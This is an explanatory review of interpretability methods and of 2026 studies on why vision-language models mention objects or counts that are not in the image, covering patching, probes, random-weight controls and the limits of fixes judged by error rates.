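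In six small language models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had a positive effect, though usually a small one, where copying the whole state had none that was detectable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, rather than to make the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess over whole-state copying disappeared. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the excess, because the trained directions had worked partly by making later positions attend more to the patched one.

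### Finding structure in anything

An analysis can also appear to explain a model that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older text model, with random weights. They searched its layers for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual test of significance, and a probe predicted the label better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations, but it doesn't help with probes, which may score well above chance on a trained model but no better than they would on a random one.

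They propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a trial. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to score errors, and then reports the uncertainty. Researchers should also run the same method on systems that lack the supposed mechanism. These could be a fully random network, a model with one randomised block, a partly trained model or the original model with shuffled labels. Each control rules out a different alternative explanation. For example, if a result survives when one block is randomised, it does not depend on what that block learned.

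Even unlimited data may not single out one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. It has two main sources. The data may not separate the candidates, as when every test photograph of a cat also shows a bed. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as when a model can name an object through either the visual tokens or the text tokens. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with the first, and more varied interventions help with the second. If several explanations still fit, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

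*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a framework in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Testing this requires an alignment map, which specifies what part of a state stands for each variable. DAS normally uses a linear map.

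If the map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak conditions any network can provably be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, each input must produce a different internal state, and some state must produce each possible answer. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the state, work out what the algorithm would do and choose a state that gives the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

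In an experiment on the task with Mary and John, such maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. They also fitted the smallest trained models in the study, which cannot do the task. Unless the map is restricted, perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Allowing only linear maps avoids this general result, but it assumes that models store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is not stored this way, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. Starting with linear maps is therefore reasonable, but it does not guarantee a sound result, since the misleading direction $a+b$ is also linear. The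 complexity of the map may also be informative, because simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed.

### Forcing a head to look at one region

The gaze-head experiments forced selected attention heads to attend to one panel of a comic strip. Suppose a head normally puts 30% of its attention on that panel, 10% on the other panels and 60% on the text. Forcing moves nearly all of its attention to the chosen panel. If attention within that panel is distributed as before, the head passes on the panel's content at more than three times the usual strength and almost nothing from the text.

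A single head might sometimes do this in an ordinary run, but a hundred may never do it at once. Each head's output could look normal while the combination is abnormal, and Liu and Chen's detectors handled that case worst. It therefore helps that a much weaker intervention redirected almost as many answers. A stricter test would record how much attention these heads give a panel in ordinary descriptions and never force them above that level.

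Forcing a head's attention onto a region can also make the head pass on information that it normally wouldn't. Every head computes values for every visual token, but if its attention to a region is zero, it passes on nothing from that region. This effect of forcing probably explains why heads that rarely followed the description still redirected answers more often than chance. Copying the heads' queries from another run is a better test of how the model normally works, because the heads then compute their own attention. In the letter task, this still moved the location in most cases.

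Success under forced attention also cannot show that a head would attend to the region without the intervention. If we replaced the head's query at the forced position with random numbers, its attention would still go to the region we chose, and only the spread within that region would change. The intervention tests only what the head passes on. Evidence about how the head selects a region has to come from unforced attention and from copied queries.

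The search would return a top 100 heads for any model, even an untrained one. An untrained model cannot describe a comic, so its answers would not be a useful comparison. Researchers could instead shuffle the panel labels before ranking the heads, then force the resulting set in the trained model. Even if the selected heads outperformed this control, they would not be unique, because two other sets also redirected most answers.

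| Problem | Checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The altered state is abnormal | Compare later activity with ordinary runs that give the same answer, and repeat the intervention at a weaker strength | Unusual combinations of normal values |
| The change wakes a silent pathway | Compare the effect with that of copying the whole state, remove the disconnected part, and block the component in ordinary runs | Parts that normally cancel, and compensation by self-repair |
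| The method finds structure in anything | Repeat it with random weights, shuffled labels or random components, and test on new inputs | Other explanations that fit the trained model equally well |
| Several explanations fit | Test rival explanations with interventions for which they predict different results | Explanations that nobody has proposed |

Some of these checks take little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that random controls need no retraining and that 20 can be enough. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would beat all 20 random sets only 4.8% of the time (1 in 21). Kadir and Sonntag used 20 random sets for each group of heads they tested.

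## Explaining one failure: reporting what is not in the image

Vision-language models sometimes mention a chair that isn't in the photograph, or count four legs on a dog pictured with five. Strictly, only the first error is object hallucination, but researchers often attribute both to the language prior, the answer a model tends to give based on what it learned from text, whatever the image shows. Several studies from 2026 used probes, patching and ablation to look for the cause inside the model, and they reached different explanations.

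### Three possible causes

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have failed in one of three ways:

- *Missing evidence*: the visual tokens contain no information about the fifth leg.
- *Unused evidence*: the visual tokens contain it, but it has almost no influence on the answer.
- *Outweighed evidence*: it moves the model towards "5", but the language prior favours "4" more strongly.

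The model answers "4" in each case. A researcher can tell the causes apart by showing the model two pictures that differ only in the extra leg and comparing the margin $m$, the logit of "5" minus the logit of "4".

Suppose $m$ is −6 for the ordinary dog. If $m$ is still −6 with the extra leg, the evidence is missing or unused, and a probe on the visual tokens can help decide which. If $m$ rises to −1, the model used the evidence but the prior outweighed it. The boundary between these cases is not sharp, since a rise to −5.7 would mean the evidence had very little influence.

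In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the evidence is missing. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects, using about 6,000 photographs in all. For each wrong answer, they used probes to check whether the model's internal states contained evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. The probes found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

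Probes make mistakes, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and let $a$ be how often the probe reports "no evidence" when there really is none. For LLaVA the probe reported no evidence in 15.6% of errors, which must include every case it correctly identified as lacking evidence:

$$(1-\mu)\,a \le 0.156 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{0.156}{a}$$

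To estimate $a$, they added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then reported no evidence. Their bound of 77.5% implies a figure of about 69%. The bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the probe recognises missing evidence at least as well in ordinary pictures as in noisy ones, which may be false. If a model recognises a banana but not its colour, the probe might still indicate evidence for "yellow", because bananas are usually yellow. Noise removes this misleading cue by hiding the banana too. The method also doesn't distinguish evidence the model didn't use from evidence that was outweighed. Making that distinction requires measuring how the evidence affects the answer.

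### Counting the legs of altered animals

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this effect with altered pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. They first trained a probe for each layer to read a number from 1 to 9 at the last position of the prompt, using ordinary photographs in which the model had counted correctly.

They then examined the errors in which the model gave the usual number. In 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe gave the correct number a probability above 50% in at least one middle layer. In later layers the usual number replaced the correct one. They counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new ordinary photographs. But a case needed only one such layer to qualify, which makes it more likely that some qualified by chance. Counting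 how often some third number passed the same test would show how much this matters.

To find out whether the readable number affected the output, the researchers used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture, an altered version and one question for both. The 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and six of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

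For each pair, they compared how much the alteration changed the probe's margin with how much it changed the model's own margin. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3-billion-parameter model, one standard deviation more change in the probe's margin went with 0.12 logits more change in the model's, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. The 7-billion-parameter model and LLaVA-1.6 also showed a consistently strong link only in later layers. A strong link is unsurprising so close to the output. The weak link in the middle layers is more informative because it suggests that the number the probe read there had little influence on the answer.

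In the 3-billion-parameter model only, they also replaced the last position's state in the ordinary run with the one from the altered run. This raised the margin by 0.07 logits when done after layer 26, by 0.22 after layer 27 and by 0.30 after the last layer. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from its attention module, which seems to bring in about half of the image information that affects the answer. The small effects of earlier swaps are harder to interpret, because the remaining layers could still draw on the ordinary picture's visual tokens.

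The last of these figures is the most informative about the cause. A swap after the final layer replaces everything the answer depends on, so 0.30 logits is the average effect of the alteration itself. That raises the odds of the correct number against the usual one by only about 35%. By the margin test, the evidence in these pictures was mostly unused, although the effect varied between pairs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, checked whether the evidence was missing. They trained an image generator to redraw ordinary pictures from a model's visual tokens after the last layer, then gave it the tokens of altered animals from the same collection. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The animals still had the altered number of legs in 93.4% of pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, although all three models almost always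 answered wrongly. The generator was trained only on real pictures, so it is unlikely to have invented the extra legs.

Li and colleagues decoded the visual tokens' states after the last layer, where the model no longer uses them, so those states cannot have influenced the answer. But if a model receives the image only at the input, any image information still present at the end must have passed through every earlier layer. Missing evidence is therefore an unlikely cause of the errors on these pictures. The decoding does not show that the language model can extract a leg count from its visual tokens, because the generator was trained separately to turn them into a picture.

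### Following the picture when told to ignore it

Li and colleagues also gave six models altered pictures with two instructions, "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image". On average, the models preferred the right answer under both instructions for only 14.7% of the pictures. They tended to rely on prior knowledge for counts, weights and settings, but on the picture for colours and sizes. In one example, a model was shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, but it still answered that watermelons are red on the outside.

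*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports the same reversal. When there was no conflict between the picture and the usual answer, five models answered 86 to 96% of questions correctly. When the two conflicted and the question asked for the usual answer, accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7%. A general preference for text knowledge over images cannot explain these errors.

Li and colleagues compared pictures with text by replacing each picture with a sentence that stated the same thing, such as "The horse has 5 legs." Models told to follow the evidence did so 73.9% of the time for sentences and 45.7% for pictures. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time for both. The prior was the same for both formats, so the difference must come from how much the evidence influenced the models. However, the sentences had an advantage because they stated the answer outright.

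Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied pictures in which the visual evidence has more influence. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where people would expect a parrot. Eleven open models gave the answer that matched the picture in 64 to 82% of such cases. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered that answer's margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13.

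The researchers also patched in states from a run with a grey copy of the picture. The evidence moved from the visual tokens to the last position between 53 and 74% of the way through the network, and at about the same depth when the picture agreed with the model's expectation. The errors therefore seem to arise in the process the model normally uses to read images, with no separate mechanism for pictures that conflict with expectation.

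They then tripled the contribution of the 20 heads that most strongly promoted the answer supported by the picture. This corrected 12 to 33% of the errors across nine models. In those cases, the visual evidence had probably reached the heads but been outweighed by the prior. In the remaining cases, the evidence may have been too weak for amplification to help. On a second set of pictures, amplifying these heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of the nine models.

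Outweighed evidence thus explains some errors about eagles and parrots, while unused evidence fits the errors about legs better. It may matter that recognising an eagle, unlike answering a question about legs, requires no counting.

### Components behind a false "yes"

Much of the research on object hallucination uses yes/no questions about objects that often appear in similar scenes but are absent from the picture. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 yes/no questions, about both present and absent objects, through each of five models. They added noise to the visual tokens, restored one attention module or MLP at a time, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the wrong one recovered.

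A component counted as part of the "grounding pathway" if restoring it had a larger average effect when the model had originally answered correctly, and as part of the "hallucination pathway" if the effect was larger when the model had answered wrongly. The averages had to differ by more than 0.3 standard deviations. The largest differences were 1.59 for grounding and 0.89 for hallucination, and each model had between 26 and 48 qualifying components.

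In all five models, restoring grounding components moved the output, on average, towards the right answer when the model had originally been right and away from it when the model had been wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that restoring a component pulls the noisy run towards the model's original answer, which was wrong in the second case. They also conclude that the language prior had changed what these components encode, but the reversal does not show this, since any component that carries the model's answer would produce the same reversal, whatever caused the error.

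The intervention provides stronger evidence. They multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5, choosing the setting on 100 questions and testing it on 400 others. In LLaVA-1.6 they weakened only the ten strongest components, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. As controls, they weakened random components by the same factor and removed the grounding components.

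| Model | Change in false "yes" rate, hallucination components weakened | Change in false "yes" rate, random components weakened | Accuracy with grounding components removed | False "yes" rate with grounding components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.4 points | +1.1 points | 50% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −2.0 points | not tested | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −14.0 points | +7.2 points | 50% | 0% |
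| InternVL3-8B | −10.0 points | +0.7 points | 51% | 48% |
| InternVL3-14B | −6.5 points | not tested | 50% | 0% |

Weakening the hallucination components cut false "yes" answers by 40 to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The random control shows that the choice of components mattered. But the reduction in LLaVA, from 5% to 3%, is about four answers if half of the 400 questions were about absent objects.

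On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, a 14-point drop in the rate of false "yes" answers would raise accuracy by seven points if nothing else changed. If accuracy stays level, the model must also deny more of the objects that are present. The hallucination components might therefore support a general tendency to say "yes" and have little to do with any particular object.

### The lamp that is not there

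*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B that shows how strong that tendency can be. The model answered "yes" to "Is there a lamp in this image?" for all 39 pictures without a lamp. It also answered "yes" all 39 times when the object in the question was present.

The researcher then applied the J-lens to the visual tokens. This tool lists the words that a state tends to make the model produce. Out of 32,000 vocabulary items, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, the lamp ranked 111th, and absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430th. The ordinary logit lens gave the same ordering. The question came before the image in these tests, so its wording could affect the visual tokens.

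When the researcher asked which of two things was in the image ("a lamp or a dog"), the model gave the exact correct word in 75 of 78 trials, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as a dog. The researcher concluded that the model has the evidence, but a bias towards "yes" overrides it when the question names only one object.

The forced choice is an easier question, however, because the model can answer it by finding the dog, without determining whether there is a lamp. A near-perfect score therefore proves only that the model can use evidence of what is present, not that it has registered what is absent. A fairer test would offer two objects and allow "neither" as an answer.

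One person obtained this result, using 39 pictures and a model from 2023. The unusual order of question and image may also have strengthened the bias, since LLaVA-1.6, a close successor, had a hallucination rate of only 13.4% in Liu and colleagues' larger sample.

### Predicting an error before it happens

If an explanation identifies the cause of an error, it should help predict which answers will be wrong. A common measure of such predictions is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

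In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error in Gemma-3-4B. They trained transcoders, which imitate each MLP with readable features, and used them to trace how image patches contributed to words in captions. In their examples, removing the ten most important patches for a word lowered its probability. As a control, they paired pictures with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" For these questions, removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect.

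They also compared the graphs for 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, as labelled by GPT-5:

| Property of the graph | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, in nodes | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers spanned | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between connected tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Spread of activity over features (entropy) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

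The last three differences were statistically significant but small. A classifier that used all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing on the same small sample. The distance between tokens contributed most, but it could just reflect the length of the questions or answers. Damianos and colleagues did not change any features to see whether hallucinations would stop, so the results only show correlations between graphs and errors. The graphs also describe answers the model has already given.

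Vankadaru and DuTell came closer to forecasting a model's decisions. They measured how clear the picture was and how strongly the model preferred the usual answer without the picture. Both factors influenced the outcome in almost every model, but together they predicted individual decisions with an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.71.

Reading the last position about five eighths of the way through the network worked better. The relative logits of the two candidate answers there predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.83 in three LLaVA models, but only 0.58 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. By that depth the model has already computed much of its answer. The method also requires someone to supply both candidates, including the one the picture supports, which a user asking about the picture would not normally know.

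### Several failures under one name

The studies agree most clearly that missing evidence is not the usual cause of errors about familiar objects, their colours or the number of legs on an animal. The findings on legs are not fully independent, because Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the same collection of altered animal images. For other content, the evidence may well be missing. Yoshida and colleagues' probes found little information about arrow directions in Qwen3-VL's encoder, and the Gemma graph for a six-fingered hand contained no feature for six.

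*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why a model might not use fine detail that its internal states contain, which is that its training concentrates on turning visual information into text. This explanation would fit details that have no common name better than it fits a fifth leg, since "leg" is an ordinary word.

The remaining disagreement probably arises partly because the studies examine different errors. An image of an altered animal conflicts with what the model has learned about that specific animal. A yes/no question about a lamp can go wrong because the model outputs "yes" by default, even if it has learned nothing about lamps. A free description of a kitchen can include a chair that isn't there because chairs often appear in kitchens, even though no question prompted the model to mention one.

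Vankadaru and DuTell found direct evidence that the first two differ. When LLaVA models answered yes/no questions about ordinary photographs without the image, they mostly gave a default "yes" or "no". On these questions, turning the relevant object grey changed the margin about as much as turning the rest of the picture grey. In the pictures with unexpected objects, turning the object grey had changed the margin more than turning the rest grey. Liu and colleagues' intervention also had uneven effects on another test, clearly reducing errors about relations between objects in three of five models but errors about attributes in only two.

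Most of the internal evidence comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, but larger models make some of the same errors. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, gave answers that matched expectations rather than the edited picture. Counting was the worst of five subjects. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur and noise also made GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon less likely to follow the picture. Outside researchers cannot inspect the internal states of these larger models, so it is unknown whether the models fail for the same internal reasons.

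### Why a successful fix does not identify the cause

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) lists many ways to reduce these errors: changes to attention or internal states, new training, different encoders, and cropping or zooming in on the image. Nullu and HIME, described earlier, remove directions associated with hallucination from the weights. A lower error rate does not by itself show that such a method has corrected the cause.

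But very different changes can correct the same error. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a chair in each of two pictures, which are identical except that only one contains a chair. It answers "yes" both times. The "yes" logit exceeds the "no" logit by 3 with the chair and by 1 without it. The table shows two possible fixes.

| | Lead of "yes" with the chair | Lead of "yes" without it | Effect of the chair |
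|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Add 2 to "no" on every question | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Make the model rely more on the image | 3 | −1 | 4 |

Both fixes produce two correct answers, so neither the error rate nor overall accuracy distinguishes them. The first only offsets a bias towards "yes" and leaves the model as insensitive to the chair as before. It would also make the model answer "no" for any object for which "yes" originally led by less than 2.

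Real interventions show similar trade-offs. When Vankadaru and DuTell added a direction based on the model's text-only answer, accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points on photographs that contradicted this answer but fell by 3 to 12 points on those that agreed with it. Overall accuracy dropped slightly. In the extreme case, Liu and colleagues' grounding control, four models stopped hallucinating because they answered "no" to everything.

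A fix may also correct errors that it should not be able to correct. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected the evidence, which supports their diagnosis. But it also corrected 12% of the errors where the probe had not detected it. More attention cannot supply missing evidence, so in those cases either the probe missed evidence that was present or the intervention changed the answer for another reason.

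Benchmark scores may not show what a fix does. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) question whether high scores reflect reliance on visual evidence. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in 12 benchmarks in seven steps and found that 29 to 48% of answers, depending on the model, never changed. On one test of object presence, 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct, close to the 92.7% accuracy on the clear pictures. This is not very surprising, because an unchanged answer is the one the model gave to the clear picture. An answer may stay the same because the model doesn't rely on the picture, but also because the blurred picture still contains enough information.

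A researcher can test a fix more directly with pairs of pictures, like the two with and without a chair, by measuring how much the chair changes the lead before and after the fix. If this effect grows, the model has become more sensitive to the image. If the lead falls equally in both pictures, the fix has only changed the default answer.
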